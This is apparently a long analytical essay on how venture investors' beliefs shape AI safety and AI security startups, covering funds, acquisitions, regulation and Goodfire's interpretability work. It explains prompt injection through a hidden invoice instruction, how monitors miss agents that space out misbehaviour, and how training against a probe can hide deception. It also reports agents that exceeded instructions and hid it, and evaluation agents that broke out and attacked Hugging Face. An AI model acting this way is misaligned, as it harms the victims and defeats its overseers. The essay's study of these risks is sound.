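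A thesis therefore seems to affect which founders get money more than which products reach the market. In deepfake detection, for example, SAIF backs SureMark. GetReal Security raised $17.5 million for similar work from investors including In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, and the cybersecurity specialists Ballistic Ventures and Evolution Equity Partners. Paladin Capital Group, another security investor, owns part of Steg AI, which puts hidden watermarks in images so people can trace their origin. Owocki thinks deepfake detection is truly defensive and could produce a company worth billions. Investors with four different reasons for caring about fake video have supported much the same thing, and customers would still have had products to choose from if SAIF had stayed out.

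Paladin also backs Unitary, which moderates online content. Juniper and Halcyon back Musubi, which does the same. A company like Apollo would be harder to find in a security investor's portfolio.

The groups are also linked through their backers, who may disagree about AI but are willing to profit from one another's companies. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's firm, is an investor in EF, according to Business Wire, and a16z has backed the EF companies Aztec and Gensyn. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, joined both EF's 2026 fundraising and Goodfire's latest round.

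### Who invested first?

If risk-focused funds invested first and general funds followed, investors' beliefs about AI risk would matter most at the start, when a company might not survive without an unusual investor. If both invested at the same time, the company could probably have raised the money without the risk-focused funds. Few of the companies have a public record good enough to show who invested first, and the order varies among those that do.

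Both risk-focused funds and general venture firms invested in Goodfire. Pipeseed lists the company's $7 million seed round of August 2024 among Lionheart's investments, but Lightspeed led that round. Menlo led the next one, and *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors but no risk-focused fund. When Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, Juniper invested again, alongside much larger firms. The earliest help from people worried about AI risk came before all these rounds, as career grants from Halcyon rather than investment.

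Asymmetric, a security startup, raised a $4.2 million pre-seed round. Startup Intros dates the round to January 2026 and lists Chad Byers, co-founder of the generalist firm Susa Ventures, as the lead. Halcyon, Ralston and Clifford also took part, so the round included investors with at least three different outlooks.

Lionheart invested in Gray Swan late. F4 Fund records the investment as a 2026 addition, when Gray Swan was already at Series A. Andon Labs went through Y Combinator, which has no AI safety thesis, more than a year before joining Seldon's programme.

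Apollo is different because it began as a nonprofit. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists it among eleven organisations that shared more than $5 million in grants. Its project was to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users. DNV later named Apollo among the first investments of Juniper's second fund, by which time donors had already paid for much of the risky early work.

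No risk-focused fund clearly took a chance on any of these five companies before general investors did. The early backers who acted out of concern about AI were usually donors. However, five companies is a small sample, and successful companies have histories that are easier to trace. SAIF's least famous startups may include several that nobody else would fund, and those would be the best evidence in its favour.

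### How much money each side has

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, Lionheart's second fund, DNV's commitment to Juniper, and SAIF's first cheques | About $29 million | Since 2023 |
| a16z's new funds | $15 billion | Announced January 2026 |
| Rounds in New Market Pitch's list | $817 million | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Since October 2023 |
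| One of the largest AI safety grant-makers | About $180 million | Each year |

The $29 million consists of $14 million for Mythos, $10 million for Lionheart, $2.5 million from DNV and roughly $2.5 million for SAIF, assuming it has written 25 cheques of $100,000. The real total is higher, because Juniper, Halcyon and Metaplanet haven't published the size of their funds. Ten times $29 million would still be only 2% of what a16z raised.

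EF has more money than the risk-focused funds, but none of it is reserved for defence. It raised $200 million in March 2026, of which $130 million went to its management company, according to F4 Fund. The other $70 million was for investing in startups of every kind.

New Market Pitch's total should exclude Airia's $100 million, which came from the company's own co-founder and so isn't evidence of what venture funds believe. It should also include two missing Goodfire rounds, which together add $200 million. The corrected total is about $917 million, or about $730 million a year, which is four times the annual giving of the large grant-maker in the table. Most of this money went to companies that protect businesses from leaks, attacks and misbehaving AI agents.

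New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* found that companies' first financings made up a third of the deals in 2026 to date but only 9.3% of the capital. This is the stage at which a small fund with unusual beliefs could make the most difference, and $100,000 goes further there because there is less competition. But the companies these funds back will soon depend on the later-stage investors who supply most of the capital.

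The grant-makers' money isn't fully separate from the investors' either. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its supporters, along with Jaan Tallinn, who founded Metaplanet. Anthropic has therefore donated to the fund that gave Apollo a grant, has invested in Goodfire, and may be a customer of both. Governments also provide funding. Adekoya puts the UK AI Safety Institute's Alignment Project at over £15 million, about twice what Lionheart has raised for its second fund.

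### What the lists leave out

Investor databases are unreliable for funds this small, so a comparison based on only one of them would be badly wrong. Fundable's *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* entry lists one investment, while Superscout reports more than 25. Fundable also lists only one investment for Halcyon. Pipeseed describes Juniper Ventures as a private equity firm specialising in management buyouts, apparently because it combined records for two firms with the same name.

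Better lists would still show only the deals that happened, because no fund publishes its rejections. If Juniper turned down fifty interpretability startups and accepted one, its beliefs would seem quite different from those of a fund that saw one and accepted it, but both funds would list one interpretability investment. Funds also usually don't publish how much they put into each company, so the table gives the same weight to a $100,000 experiment and a $50 million commitment.

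Portfolio lists tend to leave out failures, because a fund has good reason to take a failed company off its website but none to remove a famous success. Adekoya still lists DeepMind under Founders Fund more than a decade after Google bought it. If basic alignment companies fail more often than security companies, today's lists will make every fund look more interested in security than it was when it invested.

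Founders also choose their investors. Apollo's founders might have turned down a fund that didn't see deceptive AI as a risk. If so, Juniper's beliefs won it the deal but didn't change what Apollo builds. A portfolio list would look the same if a fund had instead persuaded an undecided team to work on deception.

Fund size is probably the most serious problem with this comparison. The risk-focused funds are all tiny next to a16z, so the differences in what they bought could come from their beliefs or from the size of the exits they need. A fair test would include a $15 billion fund run by people worried about AI risk and a $15 million fund run by techno-optimists, but the data contain neither. The closest available comparison is between a16z and Lightspeed, which can both make very large investments. Both backed LMArena and several security or monitoring companies. Lightspeed also backed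 Goodfire, while a16z wasn't among the investors Goodfire named in either of its last two rounds. A difference of one company is far too little evidence that a16z's manifesto shaped its portfolio.

### Data that would settle it

Comparing a fund's accepted and rejected applicants would show more about its effect than studying its portfolio alone. Suppose EF scored everyone who applied to its def/acc programme and admitted the top 40. The applicants ranked 36th to 40th and those ranked 41st to 45th would be about equally talented and motivated, but only the first group would get the money and advice. If many more of the first group were working on defence three years later, the programme would probably be responsible. If the applicants who just missed a place had raised money elsewhere and built the same things, the programme would have made little difference.

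To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% of one group and 40% of the other, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher would need about 97 applicants in each group. If each intake supplied five applicants per group, that would take around twenty intakes, so several accelerators would have to pool their records. They could do this without publishing anyone's name.

Another approach is to study funds that changed their thesis. EF had no defensive programme in 2023, ran one in 2024 and seems to have dropped the theme since. A researcher could measure the share of defensive companies in each year's intake and do the same for an accelerator whose thesis never changed. If the share rose from 10% to 40% at EF and from 10% to 20% at the other accelerator, the extra 20 percentage points would be a fair first estimate of the effect of Clifford's thesis. F4 Fund notes that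 EF publishes quarterly reviews of its portfolio, so part of the data already exists.

According to Business Wire, EF also began moving all the companies it funds to the San Francisco Bay Area in the same year, 2024, and since then they have raised money in half the time at twice the valuation. A founder who gave up on pandemic sensors in 2025 might have done so because EF had lost interest in defence, or because Bay Area investors wanted AI agents. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what each team planned to build when it applied.

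## AI security: do investors' beliefs or customers' budgets decide?

Clifford and Ralston both assume that an investor with a clear view of AI risk can change what founders build. A sceptic would reply that founders build what customers already have budgets for, so any investor who wants a return ends up backing the same products. AI security is the best place to test these two views because it has more customers and funding rounds than other kinds of safety work.

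Investors can act on a belief about AI risk without aiming to reduce harm. For example, an investor may forecast that AI agents will soon be able to hack banks, and that banks will pay for protection. Ralston wants AI to do less damage, so unlike that investor, he has a reason to fund protection that nobody will buy.

### What AI security companies sell

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent read its email and pay its suppliers. A criminal sends an invoice with a line of hidden text that tells the agent to pay a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's document as the same kind of input, and may obey either. The manufacturer could buy several kinds of protection:

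- Adversarial testing sends the agent thousands of booby-trapped invoices before launch to see which ones fool it.
- Filtering software reads each message on its way in or out and blocks the suspicious ones.
- Permission controls let the agent pay only approved suppliers, and only up to a set amount.
- Monitoring software records what the agent does and alerts a person when something looks wrong.

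Many startups sell more than one of these. AIR Security, for example, makes a firewall for agents and checks the plug-ins people add to them for malicious instructions and excessive permissions, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026).

### Why it suits venture capital

Security startups can sell to departments that already have budgets, but those budgets are growing slowly. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects that they will grow about 2.5% a year for three years, while the share spent on products for AI agents more than triples to 15%. A company that spends $100 million on security today would then spend about $108 million, including $16 million on products for agents, up from less than $5 million. Spending on these products would grow by more than the whole budget, so at least $3.5 million would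 have to come from older products.

This threatens the large security vendors that sell those older products, and they have responded by buying startups. The first eight prices below come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which covers 18 months of deals up to 2025. The last four, all from the first half of 2026, come from the *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) by Momentum Cyber, an investment bank that advises on such sales. Several of the prices are estimates.

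| Company | Buyer | Price | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Protection for AI systems |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million | Checks on AI models |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300–350 million | Control over how staff use AI |
| Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million | Filters for models and agents |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | Detection of attacks on AI |
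| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million | Monitoring of staff's AI use |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | Filters for models in use |
| Apex Security | Tenable | About $105 million | A wider search for weak points |
| SGNL | CrowdStrike | $740 million | Identity and access controls |
| Astrix | Cisco | $400 million | Identities for AI agents |
| Entro | SailPoint | $200 million | Identities for AI agents |
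| AllTrue.ai | Varonis | $126 million | Control over how companies use AI |

The median price is about $280 million, which suits a small fund far better than it suits a16z. The twelve companies together sold for about $4 billion, so a 10% stake in each would have returned less than 3% of the $15 billion a16z raised in January.

Investors can also get their money back quickly. Protect AI was valued at $400 million in August 2024, and SecurityWeek cites an estimate of $650–700 million for its sale the next year. CalypsoAI had raised a little over $40 million, according to its investor Paladin Capital Group, before F5 bought it for $180 million. If investors owned 60% of the company, they received about 2.7 times what they put in.

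Forrester attributes the acquirers' hurry partly to their need for specialists and early products, but mainly to their wish not to be the only big vendor without an AI security product. That gives these vendors considerable influence over what startups build. A founder who wants to sell the company within five years can see which vendors still lack a filter for agents and build one.

The influence can also end a category. New Market Pitch counted four funding rounds for standalone guardrail companies in 2024, worth $51 million, three in 2025, worth $21 million, and none in the first five months of 2026. By then several vendors owned a guardrail product and could add it to what they already sold, so guardrail startups could lose their funding without any investor changing its mind about AI risk. In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz,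 2026), analyst Jonathan Care said he expects the same to happen in other categories.

AI laboratories have started buying too. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo and planned to build the testing tool into Frontier, its platform for companies that manage AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Kovacs's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Cohere both announced significant security deals in October 2026.

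### How much money there is

New Market Pitch's market-research estimate of $817 million over 33 rounds is shaky. The previous section corrected it to about $917 million, but the list also leaves out Irregular's $80 million and LMArena's $100 million seed round. With those, the total for January 2025 to March 2026 is about $1.1 billion. The publisher's own pages also give different figures for 2025, with 28 rounds worth $544 million on one and 25 rounds worth $626 million on the other.

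Momentum Cyber keeps a much larger database. Its figures are better for following the market over time, but it defines the market very widely.

| Source | Period | Rounds | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Market Pitch, list of deals | January 2025 to March 2026 | 33 | $817 million |
| New Market Pitch, funding trends | January to May 2026 | 9 | $439 million |
| Momentum Cyber | 2025 | 144 | $2.3 billion |
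| Momentum Cyber | January to June 2026 | 79 | About $3 billion |

The 2025 figures are the sum of four quarters in Momentum Cyber's *AI Security Capital Markets Report* (2026). A third of the $3 billion for 2026 went to one company, Cyera, which helps businesses find and protect sensitive data. Another $565 million went to Tenex, Armadin and Kai, which mainly use AI to defend ordinary computer systems. These companies would have customers even if nobody ever attacked an AI model or lost control of one.

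Momentum Cyber also seems to have widened its definition of AI security between reports. In early March 2026, it had counted 15 AI security financings so far that quarter. A few weeks later, its *Cybersecurity Market Review Q1 2026* (2026) put the full quarter at 37. Deals reported late and a busy March must explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Taken at face value, AI security companies raised 29% more in six months than in all of 2025. US companies of all kinds raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, also 29% more than in all of 2025, according to Axios (2026), so the increase in AI security funding need not be a response to rising danger. If the definition of AI security did get wider, funding for it grew more slowly than venture capital as a whole.

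### The reasons investors gave

Alice raised $140 million in August 2026, almost five times the risk-focused funds' known total of $29 million given in the previous section. The company began in 2018 as ActiveFence, which tracked extremism, fraud and other abuse on social media. It now uses its records of that abuse to attack AI models before release, and also sells companies filters and monitoring for models in use. Alice (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Cohere among its customers and says it works with eight of the ten leading AI laboratories.

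Apax Digital, which led the round, gave a commercial reason for investing. One of its partners compared AI with the move to cloud computing, which also created a new category of security, and expected the number of targets to grow as companies adopt agents. The announcement mentions agents that went beyond their instructions and tried to hide it, but presents this as evidence of demand. Samsung and the security vendor SentinelOne also invested. None of the six risk-focused funds is among the investors Alice named.

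Alice had nearly $100 million in annual revenue, so its investors didn't need a theory of AI risk. Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, gives estimates of its value from $700 million to almost $1 billion, or seven to ten times revenue. Momentum Cyber puts the usual multiple for AI security companies at 15 to 20 or more. Alice's multiple is probably lower because much of its income still comes from its older business.

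Irregular is a better case for the influence of investors' beliefs. It tests whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and designs defences before the models come out. In September 2025, it announced $80 million in funding from Sequoia, Redpoint and others (Irregular, 2025). CTech reported that Sequoia put in the first $30 million and a second round of about $50 million followed within weeks.

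Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* recounts an early meeting at which Irregular co-founder Dan Lahav predicted that AI would soon get past standard security software without human help. Lahav showed an agent doing this in a test, though most people would have called it impossible. Irregular was earning only millions of dollars a year, and Sequoia described the wider market as undeveloped. Sequoia partner Shaun Maguire said the real threats had yet to emerge.

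So Sequoia's investment was based on a forecast. Suppose a company like Irregular will be worth $1 billion if AI agents become skilled hackers within five years, and nothing if they don't. Ignoring any discount for the wait, an investor who thinks the chance is 50% would value it at $500 million, and one who thinks the chance is 4% would value it at $40 million. If the founders ask for a valuation of $100 million, only the first will invest, even if both care only about money. Once the company has $100 million in revenue, the two investors will mostly agree about its value.

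Sequoia Capital had made a quite different argument for Apex Security, based on customers. *Partnering with Apex Security* relies on how widely businesses had adopted AI, including the use of ChatGPT in at least 92% of the Fortune 500. Sequoia could have made the same argument about almost any business software. A single firm can therefore back one security company for its foresight and another for its market, so "the firm's thesis" is a less useful idea than it sounds.

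Other companies mostly talk about customers when they raise money. Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* emphasizes that Zenity, an agent-security company, tripled its revenue in each of the past two years. Whiting's (2026) *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026* reports that Cyera's chief executive said the world's largest companies need to trust what agents can see and do. Announcements like these are partly advertising, and a fund privately frightened of AI would still have good reason to talk about revenue.

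### Did money follow the July break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, August 2026). If venture investors respond to visible danger, they should have put a lot of money into AI security after this break-in.

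But investors were already moving that way. AI security made up 37 of the 211 cybersecurity financings in the first quarter of 2026, or 18%, and 42 of 172 in the second, or 24%. Acquisitions had increased even more. McAlpine, in *Cybersecurity Capital Markets in 2026*, counts 10 purchases of AI security companies in all of 2025 and 12 in the first quarter of 2026, and the total for the first half of 2026 reached 29. Straiker, which protects companies' AI agents, raised $64 million on 30 June (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*).

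The figures since July are mixed. Cybersecurity companies completed 62 financings that month, 11% below the average for the previous year, but raised $2.5 billion, 43% of which went to identity companies, according to *Cybersecurity Market Review July 2026* (Momentum Cyber, 2026). In the third quarter, AI security made up more than a third of cybersecurity seed deals, but the number of all cybersecurity seed deals fell for the second quarter in a row, according to *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026). *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the first of those falls, which came before the break-in, using second-quarter data from DataTribe, an investor in young security companies.

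Acquirers don't seem to have rushed either. At mid-year, the bank Momentum Cyber expected 438 cybersecurity acquisitions in 2026. The Korean report *글로벌 보안 M&A 449건 '역대 최다'…협력 뒤처진 韓, 통합플랫폼 강화 서둘러야* (박, 2026) gives 449 from the bank's third-quarter review. This appears to be the updated forecast, which would be a rise of under 3%.

Several agent-security companies announced funding rounds soon after the attack, but the attack can't have inspired the companies themselves. AIR Security had a product to show by 3 September, and Alice's AI business had been growing for two years. Rein Security raised $25 million in October, after its revenue had grown eightfold since January (Orbach, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A*). The attack may have helped these founders close their rounds faster or at better prices. Its effect on what people start building won't be clear until well into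 2027, since a new company needs time to hire and build a product.

### Did money follow the law?

The EU's AI Act gives companies another reason to buy protection. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…*). A laboratory with €20 billion in turnover could face a €600 million fine, so testing that lowered the chance of the maximum fine by one percentage point would be worth €6 million.

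Earlier dates in the Act's timetable allow a rough test. The table uses Momentum Cyber's figures to compare AI security funding in the quarter containing each date with funding in the quarter before.

| Legal date | Money raised | Financings |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force, August 2024 | Up from $713 million to $1,065 million | Down from 47 to 36 |
| First bans apply, February 2025 | Down from $897 million to $342 million | Up from 33 to 45 |
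| Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models, August 2025 | Down from $1,020 million to $434 million | Down from 40 to 33 |

There is no clear pattern. This is a weak test, because investors knew the dates in advance and could have acted earlier. A few large rounds also dominate the quarterly totals. The average late-stage round since 2022 was $173 million, equal to 27 average early-stage rounds.

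The kind of product funded is more informative. Since 2022, companies that help businesses keep track of their AI systems and document the risks have raised money 114 times, more often than any other type in Momentum Cyber's database. Momentum Cyber attributes this partly to regulation. Modulos, for example, raised $10.9 million for software that automates compliance with the AI Act and similar standards. Businesses would probably not buy that software unless the law or a client required compliance.

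However, these companies tend to stay small. In New Market Pitch's figures for early 2026, they accounted for three of nine rounds but only 9.3% of the money. North America received 97% of the total. This doesn't rule out an effect of European law, since an American company can sell compliance software in Europe, but if that law were the main cause of the boom, more of the money would probably have gone to Europe. PitchBook's *AI propels next phase of cybersecurity investment* (2025) describes regulation and public spending as reinforcing business demand, which fits these figures better.

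### What economists have found

In *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, Kortum and Lerner (2000) found that the amount of money venture funds have matters, which it wouldn't if customers decided everything. They compared patents, venture investment and corporate research spending in twenty American manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. A simple correlation would have proved little, because a promising technology attracts both inventors and investors. So they used a 1979 rule change, in which the US government clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital. Funds suddenly had more to invest, for reasons unrelated to the quality of anyone's ideas.

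"Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation" estimated that a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research. Between 1983 and 1992, venture capital equaled less than 3% of corporate research spending but may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovation.

This is good evidence that investors affect how much companies invent, but much weaker evidence about investors' theses, because the rule change gave funds more money without changing what they believed. Patents are also a poor measure of invention in AI security, where a company may protect a valuable attack archive by keeping it secret. The study ends before most people had used the web.

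In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, a review of the research, Lerner and Nanda (2020) argue that venture capital suits only a narrow range of technologies and that a small number of investors shape which radical ideas get money. About 5% of the venture firms that raised funds between 2014 and 2018 accounted for half of the money raised.

The narrow range supports the sceptic, since an investor's beliefs can't make a slow, expensive technology fit a ten-year fund. The concentration supports the other side, because if a few dozen partners who know one another decide where half the money goes, their shared beliefs could matter a great deal. Their portfolios would then look alike even though belief had shaped them, so the similar portfolios of a16z, Lightspeed and Insight are weaker evidence that belief has no effect.

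In a study finalized in 2020, Gompers and colleagues asked 885 investors at 681 firms how they choose investments. Far more ranked the management team first than ranked any industry-related factor first. That fits Sequoia's account of Irregular, which praises the founders at length. But the survey can't separate liking founders from agreeing with them. For example, an investor who thinks autonomous hacking is science fiction is unlikely to consider Lahav an exceptional founder.

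### How much does AI security help with misaligned AI?

AI security companies mostly sell protection against people, such as criminals. Some of their products would also work against a misaligned AI, which is one that pursues something its makers didn't intend, but others would do very little.

Permission controls help most because they work whatever the agent's motives are. If the manufacturer's agent can pay only approved suppliers, it can't send money to a stranger, whether a criminal tricked it or it was pursuing a goal of its own. Some AI safety researchers study this approach, which they call AI control. They assume that a model may be untrustworthy and try to limit the damage it could do. The growth of agent-identity companies, which investors and acquirers now favor, is therefore good for safety even if nobody involved was thinking about misalignment.

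But companies buy agents to get work done, and tight permissions get in the way. The manufacturer might approve new suppliers by hand for a month, then let the agent approve them. A capable agent could also do harm within its permissions, for instance by writing code with a subtle flaw that it could exploit later.

Monitoring can produce far more false alarms than real ones when dangerous actions are rare. Rein's customers run thousands of agents that take millions of actions. If a monitor checked a million actions a day, one of them dangerous, and wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless actions, it would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real one. Staff would soon raise the threshold for an alert, and an agent that spaced out its misbehavior would be among the first things they missed.

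Filters are the least useful against a misaligned agent, because they screen for known attacks and forbidden content, and the agent might do damage through requests that look ordinary.

Adversarial testing helps most when the customer is a laboratory. OpenAI's safety reports for several models cite Irregular's evaluations, and Anthropic and the British government use one of its frameworks to assess risk. A laboratory that learns its model can hack has a reason to isolate it better. However, these tests measure what a model can do, not what it will try to do. They also carry a risk, since the July break-in began in a cybersecurity evaluation whose isolation failed.

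That attack also shows a mismatch between the market and the danger. Most AI security companies protect ordinary businesses that use finished models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were inside OpenAI, and no product on the manufacturer's network could have restrained them. Better defences at Hugging Face might have helped, as might a monitor within OpenAI that noticed supposedly isolated agents messaging one another. Laboratories need such monitoring most, but they are the same small group of customers that alignment tools depend on. An investor who cares about misalignment would therefore accept a smaller market to work with laboratories, while one who cares only about returns would usually tell the founders to sell to banks.

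### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Customers and acquirers probably determine most of what AI security companies build. A few investors backed these companies early because of forecasts about AI. A wish to prevent catastrophe seems to have had little effect on this part of the field, though nobody has properly measured any of these influences.

Anthropic's stock market listing may work like the 1979 rule change. Many of its employees worry about AI risk, and they are now rich or soon will be. If some of them become limited partners in risk-focused funds, those funds will have much more to invest, for reasons unrelated to what banks want to buy. A researcher could then check whether the new companies look different. If they still sell filters and permission controls to businesses, the sceptic is right. If many of them sell monitoring to laboratories, or test for deception before anyone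 asks for it, then investors' aims matter and earlier funds were too small for the effect to show. The listing may also attract ordinary investors to AI, so the researcher would have to compare funds that received the employees' money with similar funds that didn't.

Startups' early sales records would help with the other half of the question. For each company, a researcher would need the dates of the first investment and the first paying customer, and the budget that customer paid from. Investors who usually invest after the first customer are following demand, while those who invest a year or two before are betting on a forecast. The data should include the early investors' failures, because otherwise their forecasts will look more accurate than they were. It should also include what each company first planned to sell. If a team set out to detect deceptive models and ended up filtering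 a bank's email, the researcher should ask whether the bank or the investor suggested the change.

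## Interpretability and formal verification: does venture money change the research?

Interpretability companies have far fewer possible customers than AI security companies, so their investors may have more say over what the companies work on. Goodfire, an interpretability company that has raised about $207 million, began with tools for inspecting models. As its funding grew, it expanded its plans to include using those tools in training. Some safety researchers fear that using the tools in training will ruin them for inspection.

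### What the investors said they were buying

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. McGrath, the chief scientist, had led a research team at Google DeepMind. The three founders worked for months at South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people starting companies, and it later invested in Goodfire. Lightspeed led the $7 million seed round in August 2024, and Juniper, the AI assurance fund, was another early backer.

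Investors gave fuller reasons for backing Goodfire at its $50 million Series A in 2025, which Menlo Ventures led less than a year after the company's founding. In Goodfire's announcement, Deedy Das of Menlo said the team would "help enterprises truly understand, guide, and control their AI systems". Anthropic also invested. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which he called "a critical foundation for the responsible development of powerful AI".

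Das and Amodei both invested in Goodfire in the same round, although Das was describing a product for businesses and Amodei was describing a safety method. Goodfire could satisfy both because the same tool might help a bank correct its chatbot and help a laboratory look for deception.

B Capital, a smaller participant in that round, led the $150 million Series B in February 2026, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. The announcement, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, contains no statement from any investor, so the best guide to what they were funding is what Goodfire promised them. Ho wrote about learning to "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it". The company named two main uses for its platform. "Intentional design" means using interpretability to shape, correct and monitor models, and scientific discovery means extracting knowledge from models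 trained on biology or other sciences.

### Why Anthropic and Menlo would pay for safety tools

Anthropic could gain from Goodfire even if its Goodfire shares never made a profit, because better methods for understanding neural networks would help with its own models. Anthropic's stock market value is now more than $1 trillion, so any financial return from Goodfire would hardly show in its accounts.

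Menlo is in a similar position, because its stake in Anthropic was worth about $25 billion after the listing. If Menlo owned 10% of Goodfire and the company sold for $5 billion, Menlo would receive $500 million, the same as it would gain from a 2% rise in Anthropic's value. Menlo therefore has a financial reason to want research that laboratories can use, even where hospital software might earn Goodfire more. It also has a reason to dislike a discovery that embarrassed Anthropic.

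Investing in Goodfire makes sense for Anthropic and Menlo even without a strong safety thesis. A shareholder in a laboratory benefits when customers trust the laboratory's models. But both investors will value research mainly for what it does for models like Claude, and Menlo invested in Goodfire when its Anthropic stake was worth far less than it is today.

### From reading a model to changing what it learns

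A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many steps before it produces a word. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as French, sarcasm or doubt.

One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a single feature. A researcher could build one for false claims by collecting a model's activations for 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones, then finding the formula that best separates the two groups. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, sorts activations into thousands of features that no one chose in advance. People or other AI systems then label the features.

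Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let customers find features in their own models and adjust them. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, was an early partner. Its co-founder Patrick Hsu said in Goodfire's Series A announcement that the tools had extracted new biological concepts from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model.

McGrath explained the move into training in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published the same day as the Series B announcement. He describes training today as expensive guesswork. Developers choose the data, train the model, test it, adjust the data and try again, with little idea of what the model learned from any one example.

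His example is a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to break the change that one such text would make into separate features. The text would have strengthened features for maths, pirate talk, encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer who wants only the maths could then, in principle, keep the maths features and discard the rest.

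McGrath admits that deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the training data still favors pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. He says other methods do work, and he groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop". Backprop, or backpropagation, calculates how each number inside the model should change to reduce its errors.

The safety argument for intentional design is that models often learn unintended lessons from their training data. McGrath cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A developer who could predict such effects could block them. The same ability would also improve the product, because developers would need fewer examples to teach each skill, making training cheaper and models more capable.

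A later project may avoid some of the controversy. In September 2026, Ai2, an American AI research institute, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open models to study preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader improvements. Removing a bad example from the data doesn't reward the model for passing an internal check, so there is less reason to worry that the check will stop working.

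### The experiment that halved hallucinations

Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. They are hard to train away in long answers because someone has to check every claim before training can reward the accurate ones. *Features as Rewards* (2026) tests a less laborious substitute for this checking, in which probes use the model's activations to estimate its uncertainty about each claim.

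Goodfire's researchers used these estimates as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more common. For example, if the model writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and the probe detects signs of doubt, the model receives a higher reward for correcting or avoiding the claim. Over many examples, it makes fewer such claims.

The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, which processed the same text but never changed. If it had read those of the model in training, that model could have earned a high reward either by making fewer false claims or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detected the false claims. With a frozen copy, the model in training can affect the probe's reading only through the words it writes. It might still learn to phrase false claims in a way that the copy's activations don't mark as doubtful,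 but that is probably harder.

Goodfire ran the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and measured the results with LongFact++, a benchmark for long factual answers. The company says hallucinations fell by half, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Self-Correction Cuts LLM Hallucinations 58%* gives the more exact figure.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, reports no unwanted side effects and that the probe still worked as a monitor after training. McGrath adds that the approach held up through billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of reinforcement learning, and he was surprised the probe could still detect hallucinations in the changed model.

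This is a good result, but it comes from one fairly small model and one kind of task. The probe also responds to the model's uncertainty rather than to error itself. If thousands of web pages repeat the wrong birthday for a minor composer, the model may be confident in that date, in which case the probe won't detect the error. The system can also use the probe to choose the most reliable of several draft answers, which takes extra computing power for every question. A customer would want to know how many hallucinations return when the probe is switched off.

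The experiment's main limit for AI safety is that it studied hallucination, not deception. A model that gets a date wrong gains nothing by concealing its uncertainty, but a model pursuing a hidden goal would do better if its activations looked harmless. Training against a probe might push such a model toward this, which the experiment didn't test.

### Does training against a detector wear it out?

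Critics call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". In the online discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability*, one critic argued that training degrades any detector used this way, and asked whether Goodfire was managing the risk properly.

Suppose a model has 100 ways of deceiving its users, and a detector catches 90 of them. Developers then train the model until the detector finds nothing. Perhaps the training removes 60 of the 90 and changes the other 30 into a form the detector can't recognise. With the 10 that the detector always missed, the model still has 40 ways of deceiving users. It is less deceptive than before, but because the developers no longer see any deception, they may release a model they would otherwise have held back.

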